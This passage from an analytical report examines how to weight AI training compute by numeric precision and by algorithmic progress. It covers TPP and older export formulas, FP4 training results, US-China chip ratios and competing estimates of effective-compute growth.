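Using the highest value makes sense for an export limit, because a seller can't get under the limit by quoting the chip's worst format. It's less suitable for an index of training. A chip's TPP rises when the manufacturer adds an unusually fast format, whether or not anyone can train in it. IFP also warns that TPP can mislead in comparisons between Hopper and Blackwell because it treats speeds in different formats as directly comparable, which they aren't for many AI workloads.

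Weighting operations by bit length would also change the measured growth of training compute. If all of GPT-1's operations were 32-bit and all of GPT-6 Astra's were 8-bit, each of Astra's would count a quarter as much as one of GPT-1's. The increase between the two models would shrink from over 50 million-fold to over 12 million-fold, or from about 9.2× a year to 7.7×.

### Earlier export measures

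US officials have been trying to weight operations by their bit length for decades. In the 1980s, one of their criteria for computer exports was the "processing data rate", which *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"* (Lawrence, 1989) described as essentially a bit processing rate. Officials calculated it by dividing the average number of bits in an instruction and its operands by the time the instruction took. TPP leaves out the instruction's bits but is based on much the same idea.

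Composite theoretical performance (CTP) was the next measure, and officials used it for more than a decade. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) contains the official text. For each part of a computer that does arithmetic, the adjustment for word length (the number of bits in each number) was:

theoretical performance = calculating rate × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96)

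A 64-bit operation counts as 1, a 32-bit operation as 0.67 and a 16-bit operation as 0.5. Extending the formula to the formats now common in AI would give 0.42 for 8 bits and 0.375 for 4 bits. The weight falls much more slowly than the bit length and never drops below a third. Under TPP, a 4-bit operation has a sixteenth of the weight of a 64-bit one.

Under CTP, a chip whose speed doubled each time the number of bits halved would have scored 1 in 64 bits, 1.33 in 32 bits and 2 in 16 bits. CTP used the highest score, as TPP does, so chips got extra credit for speed on short numbers. By 2006, cheap processors had gained multimedia instructions that worked on short numbers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that counting them overstated the scientific capability of such systems by up to a factor of two.

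Its replacement, adjusted peak performance, counted only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplied the total by 0.9 for vector processors, which work on long lists of numbers at once, and by 0.3 for all others. The 0.3 roughly approximated how the two kinds of machine compared on a range of applications. A processor without 64-bit arithmetic scored zero. The agency kept CTP for microprocessors sold separately, so for a while the same rules contained two different precision weights. Other proposals since 1999 had included formulas with memory or link speeds, but the agency found that all the alternatives had problems of definition or needed even more confidential data from manufacturers.

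Officials also had to convert the old limits to the new formula. For some of them, they looked for a chip whose CTP matched the old limit, calculated its score under the new formula and rounded up. The lowest limit, 6 million theoretical operations per second, was close to the performance of an Intel 386 processor and became 0.00001 in the new unit.

The weight on short number formats went from substantial to zero because officials were interested in scientific supercomputers. TPP counts these formats again because AI chips do most of their work in them. None of these formulas came from measuring how much an operation in a short format contributes to training a model.

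### An advantage of 21 times or 49

The choice of format has a large effect on comparisons between the US and China, since China's main domestic chips have no 4-bit mode. IFP estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, the US would get 21 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026 if Blackwell chips are rated in FP8, and 49 times as much if they are rated in FP4. An earlier IFP report, which used TPP, put the ratio at 31.

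Most of the gap between 21 and 49 comes from IFP's assumption that 70% of US production can use FP4. That figure combines the 63% share IFP attributed to Nvidia with 7% for Google's TPUs, which have a 4-bit integer mode that works for inference but not for training. Tripling the weight of that 70% and leaving the other 30% unchanged multiplies the US total by 2.4 (0.7 × 3 + 0.3). China's total stays the same, so the US advantage rises from 21 to about 50, which matches the published 49 within rounding.

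IFP used FP8 for its main comparisons and expected the real advantage to fall between the two figures. Its case against the higher figure is strongest for decode, where memory bandwidth is usually the limit. A Hopper chip can store parameters in 4 bits and convert them to 8 bits for the arithmetic, which halves the data it has to read, just as on a Blackwell chip. Blackwell's 4-bit circuits can help more in prefill, which needs more arithmetic, but even there, IFP noted, many models mix 4-bit numbers with longer ones and so can't make full use of the circuits.

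The format also affects the cost of catching up. IFP estimates that the H200 offers 70% of the B300's training performance per dollar if the B300 runs in FP8, but only about 20% if it runs in FP4. The estimated gain to China from allowing H200 exports therefore depends heavily on whether American developers can train in 4 bits.

### How long new formats take to spread

Developers have generally been slow to adopt new formats. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) covers 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025. A program searched each model's technical report and code for terms such as "fp16", and a language model then inferred the format from the surrounding text. This identified the format of only 272 models, about a third. Researchers checked the results against 194 entries they had labelled by hand and found 8 mistakes.

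FP16 and BF16 both gained early users in their first two years, were used in half of models around the third, and became the default within five. If FP8 follows the same path, it will be standard by around 2028. Epoch AI expected that 4-bit training might follow later, but noted that keeping training stable at such low precision was still difficult.

Epoch AI's study counts models, while an index of training counts operations, so the two can give quite different dates for the same change. The study found that early adopters of a new format tended to be large models, often around or above the 90th percentile for compute in their year. One run the size of Grok 4's uses as many operations as 600 runs the size of Llama 2-70B's. A format could therefore account for most of the world's training compute while only a small minority of models used it. The data may not show this when it happens, because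 many of the best-known recent models come from companies that publish few details of their training.

This may be why descriptions of FP8 adoption differed so much in 2025. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* described FP8 training as widely adopted. IFP described it as still in early adoption, with most models using 16-bit formats. Both could be right if the largest developers had switched and the rest hadn't. If Epoch AI is right that the leading labs now train in 8 bits, the largest runs switched well before 2028.

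The evidence on FP4 is less clear. In December 2025, industry experts told IFP that companies were not yet using Blackwell's extra 4-bit speed to train models. Google and Anthropic mainly used TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which couldn't train in 4 bits, while OpenAI, xAI and Meta had chips that could. OpenAI had used some 4-bit numbers to train its open model GPT-OSS, but mixed them with longer ones in a way that ran only on the chips' 8-bit circuits, so an index that relied on the label "4-bit" would have overstated that run's speed.

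*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) treats stable NVFP4 training at scale as already established, but leaves open whether its own findings would hold for larger production runs. Outsiders may not learn when a leading company trains its main model in FP4, since companies rarely disclose the number formats they train in.

### How well 4-bit training works

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes a 12-billion-parameter model that Nvidia trained twice on 10 trillion tokens, once in FP8 and once in the 4-bit format NVFP4. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for each run, similar to Llama 2-70B and less than a thousandth of GPT-6 Astra. For most of the run, the NVFP4 model's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was less than 1% higher than the FP8 model's. The gap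 widened to slightly over 1.5% near the end, when developers progressively shrink the parameter updates.

The 4-bit and 8-bit models did about equally well on most tests. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, they scored 62.58% and 62.62%. The main exception was coding, where the 4-bit model averaged 56.7% and the 8-bit model 59.5%, though the researchers suspected noise in the tests.

Agrusa and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, studied which parts of published recipes matter by training two models on up to a trillion tokens each. One has 8 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. The other, a mixture-of-experts model, has about 30 billion but uses only about 3 billion for any one token. Starting from Nvidia's 2025 recipe, they made four changes to the larger model's recipe one at a time, including a more accurate way of rounding the corrections without bias and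 a choice between two scale factors for each block. Each change lowered the loss.

With all the changes in place, the 30-billion-parameter model finished with a loss less than 0.81% above that of the same model trained in BF16. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap was less than 1.2%. These gaps are 0.36 and 0.24 percentage points smaller, respectively, than with the 2025 recipe. The improvements are small, and confirming them took repeated runs. Three runs of the older recipe differed in training loss by about 0.06% on the larger model and 0.03% on the smaller one.

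All these results depend on keeping the last 15% of the model's layers in BF16. When the researchers put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model into 4 bits, training became unstable and diverged after 300 billion tokens. Earlier work had found that a close variant of the recipe worked without any 16-bit layers, but only on small models and short runs. Agrusa and colleagues concluded that some layers need more precision than 4 bits can provide, no matter how careful the rounding.

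Short tests are also poor at picking the best recipe. The ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better than the strongest one early on. Even the study's full trillion tokens cover only the first 4% of the 30-billion-parameter model's normal schedule of 25 trillion.

### A weight for FP4, worked out from these results

The following illustrative calculation turns the results into a rough weight for a chip that trains in FP4, taking the chip's 8-bit training speed as 1.

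Start with speed. On a B300, 4-bit operations run at 3 times the 8-bit speed and BF16 operations at half of it. If 15% of the layers do 15% of the operations, the time for one unit of work is

0.85 ÷ 3 + 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.283 + 0.300 = 0.583

The chip therefore runs 1 ÷ 0.583 = 1.71 times as fast as in FP8, rather than 3 times, because the 16-bit layers take just over half the time despite being a small part of the work. Even if 4-bit arithmetic took no time, the speedup would be only 3.3×.

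The developer would also have to train for longer to remove the extra loss. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports an experiment that can be used to estimate how much longer. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model in both NVFP4 and MXFP4, a coarser 4-bit format that shares each scale factor among 32 numbers instead of 16. The loss was about 1.5% above BF16's with NVFP4 and 2.5% above it with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss, so removing one percentage point of the extra loss took about 36% more training.

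At 1.36 times the training for each 1% of gap, a gap of 0.81% requires 1.36^0.81 = 1.28 times as much training, which lowers the B300's weight from 1.71 to 1.34. A gap of 1.2% requires 45% more training and lowers the weight to 1.19.

A developer can also reduce loss by training a larger model, which may take less compute than training on more tokens. If loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.05, closing a 0.81% gap in loss takes 1.0081^20 = 1.175 times the compute, or about 17% more, and the B300's weight is 1.46. With a 1.2% gap, the weight is 1.35. The exponent of 0.05 is an assumption, and it is higher than the roughly 0.03 that the MXFP4 experiment implies.

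The same calculation gives a much smaller benefit for a B200, whose 4-bit speed is only twice its 8-bit speed. In each range, the lower weight comes from the token price and the higher one from the assumed exponent.

| Chip | 4-bit speed ÷ 8-bit speed | With 15% of the work in BF16 | Also with a 0.81% loss gap | Also with a 1.2% loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 2 | 1.38 | 1.08–1.17 | 0.95–1.09 |
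| B300 | 3 | 1.71 | 1.34–1.46 | 1.19–1.35 |

A B200 might gain almost nothing from training in FP4, or even lose by it. Its 4-bit mode does not raise its TPP, which is about right. The B300's 4-bit mode raises its TPP by a factor of 1.5, slightly above the top of the range.

Several factors could change these weights. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and the extra steps that make 4-bit training stable also take time, so the speedup in practice may be smaller. On the other hand, 8-bit runs aren't purely 8-bit either. Nvidia's 8-bit comparison run kept 3 of its 62 blocks of layers in BF16, which would slow a run by about 5%. FP8 may also account for some of the loss gap, because Agrusa and colleagues measured the gap against BF16. Nvidia's researchers found that switching to BF16 for the last part of training reduces the gap, though that part then runs much more slowly.

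The largest uncertainty is whether the loss gap matters. If test scores are the right measure, the 12-billion-parameter model shows little penalty for 4-bit training, and the B300's weight should be close to 1.71. But on most of Agrusa and colleagues' tests, the difference between the old recipe and the new one was smaller than the spread among three runs of the old recipe, even though the new recipe's loss was clearly lower. Test scores may therefore be too noisy to detect a penalty that would cost a lot of money in a large run.

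To compare the US and China, one could apply the B300's weight of 1.34 to 1.46 to Nvidia's 63% of US production and keep TPUs, which can't train in 4 bits, at a weight of 1. This would raise IFP's estimate of the US-to-China ratio from 21 to about 25 to 27, well short of 49. The calculation overstates the US lead because it treats all of Nvidia's production as B300s.

### Weighting the operations in a run

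An index of training runs counts operations that have already happened, so it should weight each operation by how much it contributed to the run rather than by how fast the chip performed it.

The loss gap also gives an estimate of how much a 4-bit operation is worth. The two runs did the same number of operations, but a BF16 run could have matched the 4-bit run's loss with 1 ÷ 1.28 = 78% as many, or 85% under the assumed exponent. If the 15% of operations that stayed in BF16 count in full, each 4-bit operation is worth between 0.74 and 0.82 of a BF16 operation. The larger gap for the 8-billion-parameter model gives 0.64 to 0.75.

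Counting every operation alike gives 4-bit operations the same weight as 16-bit operations, which is somewhat too high. Weighting by bit length gives them a quarter of the weight, which is far too low. The abandoned CTP formula gives them 0.375 ÷ 0.5 = 0.75 of the weight, which is within the range, though its designers had quite different computers in mind. Epoch AI's decision to leave number formats out of its training-compute estimates therefore looks reasonable. If every operation in a 2026 run were worth 0.75 of an operation in a 2018 run, an index that ignored the difference would overstate growth by a third over eight years, or under 4% a year.

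The weight for FP8 is probably closer to 1. Nvidia's 2025 recipe ended up about 1.5% behind FP8 on the 12-billion-parameter model and about 1.5% behind BF16 on the 8-billion-parameter one. The similar gaps suggest that FP8 loses little accuracy compared with BF16, though the evidence is weak because the models and run lengths differed.

### When a format's weight should change

In an index of training runs, each run's operations take the weight of the format its developer used. FP4 therefore enters the index with the first run that uses it, and nobody has to choose a date for recognising it. Evidence about accuracy determines the weight, and a better recipe would raise it. Whether to attribute that increase to precision or to algorithmic progress is a separate decision, but the index must not count it as both.

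An index of chips needs a date for changing the weight, because the weight stands for work that a chip could do. One option is to change it as soon as chips support the format. This is easy because specifications are public, but it would have tripled the B300's weight when, according to the experts IFP spoke to, companies weren't using its extra 4-bit speed for training. Another option is to wait until most models use the format, but that could be too late. If FP4 spreads as slowly as FP16 and BF16 did, half of all models might not use it until around 2028 or later, and by then the largest developers could have been relying on it for years.

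An index of what chips could do should probably change its FP4 weight once someone has shown that the format stays accurate over a long run at close to the scale of leading models. The published FP4 runs fall well short of that scale, although the 12-billion-parameter model is a good start. The new weight for a B300 should then be about 1.2 to 1.5, depending on the best recipe available, rather than 3. An index of how companies actually use their chips should phase the weight in. For example, if developers did a fifth of their B300 training in FP4, the average weight would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.34 = 1.07.

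Missing information about formats is a much smaller problem for training runs than for chips. The format is unknown for two-thirds of the models in Epoch AI's adoption study, but using a weight of 1 for a run that was in FP4 overstates its compute by only about a third, or perhaps a half, while even Epoch AI's "confident" estimates of training compute can be off by a factor of 3. For chips, using a weight of 3 instead of 1.34 more than doubles the total for a fleet of B300s, a larger difference than the uncertainty in most of the chip counts.

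## Weighting compute by algorithmic progress

Better chips and shorter number formats let a developer do more operations, while better training methods reduce the number needed to reach the same result. Effective compute is the operation count adjusted for that reduction.

### Effective compute and the compute multiplier

The formula is

effective compute = training compute × (algorithmic efficiency now ÷ algorithmic efficiency in the reference year)

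The fraction in brackets is the compute multiplier, or how many times as much compute the reference year's methods would need to produce an equally good model. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP with a multiplier of 3 has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ reference-year FLOP.

Effective compute is training compute times a multiplier for algorithmic progress, so the annual growth factors of the two multiply. Training compute for the largest language models has been growing about 5× a year. If the multiplier grows 3× a year, effective compute grows about 15×, and if the multiplier grows 60×, effective compute grows about 300×. Published estimates of the multiplier's growth cover the whole range from 3× to 60× a year.

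In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho illustrates the formula with a graph. The horizontal axis shows training compute, with each step a factor of ten, and the vertical axis shows capability. Training the same kind of model with more and more compute produces a rising line. A better method moves the line to the left, and the horizontal distance between the old line and the new one is the compute multiplier.

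An analyst can measure that distance by asking how much less compute the new method needs to match a model the old method produced, or how much more compute the old method would need to match a model the new method produced. The two answers are the same if the lines are parallel, and one number is then enough for runs of every size. Much of the disagreement about the multiplier comes from evidence that the lines aren't parallel.

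The word "algorithmic" is also imprecise. Ho prefers "software progress" because better training data raises the multiplier too. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge objects to using "algorithmic progress" for all gains not explained by compute.

### Matching AlexNet with fewer operations

The idea of multiplying compute by an efficiency gain goes back at least to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). The two OpenAI researchers used public code to train successors to AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the modern interest in neural networks. They then counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images.

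By 2019 the most efficient classifier, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times fewer training operations than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations. Training efficiency had doubled every 16 months, which is growth of about 1.7× a year.

They then multiplied the 25× efficiency gain up to 2018 by the 300,000× growth in compute for the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018, and estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million×. They called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest. The 25× came from matching a 2012 classifier, which was a small job by 2018, while the 300,000× came from the largest runs in the field. Multiplying them assumes that an efficiency gain on small runs carries over to very large ones.

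Hernandez and Brown thought 25× was more likely too low than too high. Translation systems had become 61 times more efficient in three years. The method also leaves out the gain from doing something for the first time, since it can only measure progress after a system has reached the target. They guessed that DQN, an early game-playing system, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute or more to play Go as well as AlphaGo did.

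Even in this fairly controlled test, small decisions changed the result. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and counting only those 62 would have cut the estimate from 44× to 30×. A smoother schedule for lowering the learning rate often raised a newer model's measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4.

### Fitting a curve to published language models

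For language models, the most widely cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected published results instead of retraining models, and started from a known scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data:

loss = A ÷ Nᵃ + B ÷ Dᵇ

One way to estimate algorithmic progress is to assume that better algorithms act like extra parameters and extra training data, multiplying each by a factor that grows by a fixed percentage every year. A model from 2020 then behaves like a larger model from 2014 trained on more text. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data.

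"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates how quickly algorithmic progress multiplies the effect of training compute, using the losses of about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard text datasets. In the preferred version of its statistical model, the multiplier doubled every 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Pooling all the versions tried gave a doubling time of 7.5 months, the source of the usual figure of 3× a year. The preferred version would give 3.9× a year.

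Extrapolating the pooled rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a multiplier of 22,000. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so by this estimate effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. The researchers were wary of this extrapolation because they had not seen a gain of even 10,000× in their data, and because it ignores the possibility that a method's benefit depends on the size of the run. They also tested versions in which the slope of the scaling law changed over time. Those predicted held-out results about as well as the versions with a constant slope, so they could not tell from the data which was right.

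The estimate covers only pre-training, and it can't separate better data from better algorithms. It also assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given date. Ho has since called that assumption clearly false, and Parker Whitfill has argued that it could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute different developers needed for the same capability varied by a factor of up to 61. A single multiplier for each year would hide that variation, which matters a great deal if the index compares companies.

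### The missing gains

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000× efficiency gain by training small language models with and without the main innovations of 2012 to 2023. They started from the LSTM, the standard language model design before the transformer, which today's leading models use.

At the level of performance that a transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations they tested together gave a multiplier of 7.9. They then multiplied this by other papers' estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, which were about 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better tokenization. The total was about 76×, or about 1/290 of 22,000×.

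They concluded that the missing factor came mostly from scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the run, so a small experiment shows only a little of it.

### Why a multiplier holds only at a stated scale

An invented example shows how this works. Let F be the training compute in FLOP, and suppose that capability is

- 10 × log₁₀(F) with the old algorithm;
- 11 × log₁₀(F) − 21 with the new one.

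At 10²¹ FLOP both algorithms score 210, so the multiplier is 1. At 10²⁵ FLOP the new algorithm scores 254, and the old one would need 10²⁵·⁴ FLOP, 2.5 times as much, to match it. At 10²⁷ FLOP the new algorithm scores 276 and the multiplier is 4. Below 10²¹ FLOP the new algorithm is worse. At 10¹⁹ FLOP its multiplier is 0.63, and a researcher with only that much compute would probably discard it.

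The multiplier also depends on the direction of the comparison. Matching the old algorithm's 10²⁷ FLOP model takes 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the new algorithm, a 3.5× reduction. Matching the new algorithm's 10²⁷ FLOP model with the old algorithm takes 4 times as much compute. Hernandez and Brown measured a reduction on an old target and then used it to scale up the compute of the largest new runs, which is valid only if the lines are parallel.

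Now suppose that a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and two years later trains another with 10²⁷, using the new algorithm both times. Its compute has grown 100×, but its effective compute measured against the old algorithm has grown 158×, because the multiplier rose from 2.5 to 4 even though the algorithm did not change. If the new algorithm were the reference, the multiplier would have stayed at 1 and effective compute would have grown 100×.

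Gundlach and colleagues found the same effect in real designs. They considered a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, identical except that each used more compute than the last. The algorithmic multiplier grew about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stayed at about 2 when measured against ordinary transformers. Anyone publishing an index of effective compute therefore needs to state its reference algorithm as well as its reference year.

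They used the slopes from their experiments to extrapolate to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for large runs in 2023. The change from LSTMs to the first well-studied transformers accounts for 352×. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to the balance between parameters and data, contributes another 3.7×, and the innovations that help equally at every scale contribute 2.6×. These factors multiply to about 3,360×, and 88% of that gain, measured in logarithms, depends on scale.

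The 3,360× falls short of the 22,000× by a factor of 6.5, which they suggest could come from better data, errors in the slopes or many small innovations they didn't test. They describe 3,360× as about 2.1× a year over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, but the 22,000× covered only the nine years from 2014. Over nine years, 3,360× would be about 2.5× a year, so the different periods explain part of the apparent difference in rates.

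According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation to the target spans about five orders of magnitude, and a small error in a slope grows with each one. An earlier version of the paper gave a gain of more than 20,000× at 10²³ FLOP, while the November 2026 version gives 3,360× at 1.3 × 10²². Few researchers have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap between the two designs. The finding that the multiplier depends on scale looks much firmer than any particular value of the multiplier.

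Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* used the earlier version to show how much the choice of scale matters. Between 2017 and 2025, the multiplier rose 21,400× with compute growing as it actually did, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose 155×, doubling about every 13 months, and most of that rise came from the one-off switch from LSTMs to transformers.

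### Methods that need scale, and methods that don't

Some innovations seem to help at any model size. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) by training two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They added one method at a time and recorded how many training steps the model needed to match the unmodified version. The table gives the compute multiplier for each method.

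| Method | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Multi-query and sparse attention, which reduce the memory or computation a model needs to process earlier text, made the smaller model less efficient and nearly broke even on the larger one. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a model in a steady range, and rotary embeddings, which encode how far apart two tokens are, helped at both sizes. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that developers could keep improving their models even if governments froze their access to compute.

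The results support a weaker claim. The multipliers for multi-query and sparse attention never exceeded 1, so the evidence that they help at large scale comes from other studies. The methods that helped at both sizes helped less on the larger model, and the combined multiplier fell from 3.5 to 1.8 as the model roughly doubled in size. If this decline continued, the gain would disappear well before the size of a real model. Layer normalisation and rotary embeddings are widely used, so the decline probably levels off, but two sizes are too few to show where.

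Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain from mixture-of-experts models as 2× at every scale. Forethought cites two studies that disagree on the size of the gain but both suggest that 2× is too low for large runs. One found 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other found 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, with the gain still rising as compute grew.

Filtering the training data may lose its value as runs grow. According to a paper that Forethought mentions, filtering helps when compute is small and hurts when there is enough of it.

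### How much comes from data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) separate the effects of training data and model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public collection of training text, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests.

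Training on the newest text took 12 times less compute than training on the oldest to reach the same score, and the newest recipe took 3.7 times less than the oldest. Changing both at once gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, so multiplying the separate gains to get 44× would overstate the total by a factor of three. Forethought describes a similar result in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, where a group of transformer improvements should have given 3.5× together but gave 1.3×.

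Patel and Han give several reasons why their 1.57× is so far below 3×. Their runs were too small for scale-dependent methods, with the largest about a hundred-millionth the size of GPT-6 Astra's. They tested only short texts and used the same tokenizer throughout, and other benchmarks could have favored different data. They also suspect that careful filtering matters more for small models, which have little capacity to waste, and that large models gain more from the quantity of data. They think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, which a multiplier measured in small runs would not capture.

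### Catching up with a fixed score

The highest estimates measure something different, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls after a model first reaches it.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell from 2023 to 2025. For a given score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the author picked out each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model that had reached it. A line fitted through those models by release date gives the rate of decline. Across a range of scores, the median decline was 16× a year, and a weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgement, was about 60×. Taking other evidence into account, the author expected about 20×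 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Most of these lines have only a few points. Epoch AI notes that at one score level the method gives 30,000× a year. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold reduction over a year gives 5¹², or about 244 million×. This figure mostly reflects two companies using very different amounts of compute to train similar models in the same summer.

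A method based on the least compute needed to reach each score also favours developers who follow others, because they can use distillation, which means training on the output of a stronger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT with 3% of its training budget. But Ho points out that distillation doesn't help anyone get beyond the best existing model, because it needs a better model to learn from. The rate of catching up is therefore useful for estimating how soon more companies will be able to afford a given capability, but it is a poor basis for weighting the largest runs.

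Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure progress among the leading models, leaving out distilled ones. They combined many benchmarks into one capability score and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the slope of the line and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k, 0.168, is the average across three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family differ in size but share the same data and algorithms. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly multiplier is e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6×.

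Because k is in the exponent, a modest error in it changes the estimate a lot. The Llama 2 models had a slope of 0.20, which gave an estimate of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 had a slope of 0.12, which gave 20×. The researchers couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. They acknowledge that their equation also assumes k is constant, which rules out scale dependence.

In February 2026 Ho's best guess was that training efficiency improves 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This covers all of training, including post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. He noted, as a reason for doubt, that this rate implies a million-fold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two have fairly similar designs. Better data and scale dependence could explain much of that gain, but he wasn't sure they could explain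 all of it.

### Why the rates differ

| Estimate | Evidence | Growth of the multiplier per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models retrained with each year's recipe and data, 2019–2025 | 1.6× |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers retrained to AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small models retrained, then extrapolated to 10²² FLOP, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
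| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Scaling law fitted to published results, 2012–2023 | 3× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Capability scores of leading models against compute | 6× |
| MIRI | Least compute to reach each score, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |

Estimates of algorithmic progress are higher when researchers control less of the training. In a retraining experiment, the researchers choose the compute and the data, so little besides the algorithms can affect the multiplier. Researchers who work from published models rely on estimates of their compute, and any compute those estimates miss is counted as algorithmic progress. Post-training is probably the largest source of missed compute, because companies publish little about how much it uses.

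Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on how performance is measured. Older language-model studies measured loss, which barely reflects the gains from post-training, while benchmarks reflect them strongly. Epoch AI has estimated that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as if they had been trained with about 10× the compute. They also use far more compute per answer, so part of that gain comes from shifting compute from training to use. Developers can also train specifically for popular benchmarks, which raises the estimates further.

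*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates of efficiency progress, giving each a weight, and notes that the one based on retraining is much lower than the others. Pooling makes sense when several studies measure the same thing with different errors. But averaging the estimates in this section would mix small runs with large ones and pre-training with all of training, so the resulting weight would not apply to any particular scale.

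For an index of large pre-training runs, a rate of about 2× to 3× a year seems most defensible for the years up to 2023. Both the fitted scaling law and the extrapolated experiments support it, although the experiments suggest that much of the growth would not have happened if compute had stayed constant. The evidence for later years is much weaker. Gundlach and colleagues stop at 2023, and Patel and Han go up to 2025 but only with very small pre-training runs. The estimates for 2024 and 2025 based on released models omit most post-training compute, because companies seldom publish it.

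### Counting the same gain twice

An index that multiplies factors for chips, precision and algorithms can count the same improvement twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that this may explain some of the higher estimates, including a guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His definition of algorithmic progress includes running a model more efficiently on its hardware. The post's author admits to having no experience training language models, but the double counting is easy to check with numbers.

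Suppose a company's chips have a peak speed of 100 units and run at 60% utilisation, so they deliver 60. The company doubles the number of chips, but the larger cluster has trouble exchanging data, so utilisation falls to 40% and the chips deliver 80. Then engineers rewrite the software and get utilisation back to 60%, so the chips deliver 120. Training compute per day has doubled. If the analyst also credits the engineers with a 1.5× algorithmic gain, the index counts their work twice and shows growth of 3×.

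The simple count of 2× is right, but growth would have been only 1.33× without the engineers' work. An outsider sees utilisation of 60% before and after, and attributes the whole increase to chips. Steady utilisation can therefore take a lot of engineering, none of which appears in an index as algorithmic progress.

Low-precision training causes the same confusion. The gain from a chip's fast 4-bit mode also depends on a recipe that keeps training accurate in 4 bits, so an analyst could reasonably attribute it to hardware or to algorithms. The B300's weight for FP4 training was about 1.34 in the earlier calculations. An analyst who used that weight and also credited the recipe with a 1.34× algorithmic gain would count the same gain twice and get about 1.8.

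An index avoids both errors if it attributes to the chips anything that changes how many operations they complete per second, and to the multiplier anything that changes how many operations a model needs. Hernandez and Brown's figures follow this rule, since they leave out gains from lower precision and better use of chips. FlashAttention's gain belongs to the chips, because it rearranges the calculation so that a chip spends less time moving data. In Sanderson and colleagues' larger model, it cut training time from 484 minutes to 320, but its multiplier in FLOP was exactly 1. A 4-bit recipe affects both the chips and the multiplier. It speeds up the chips but slightly lowers the multiplier, because rounding errors mean that the model needs more operations to reach the same loss.

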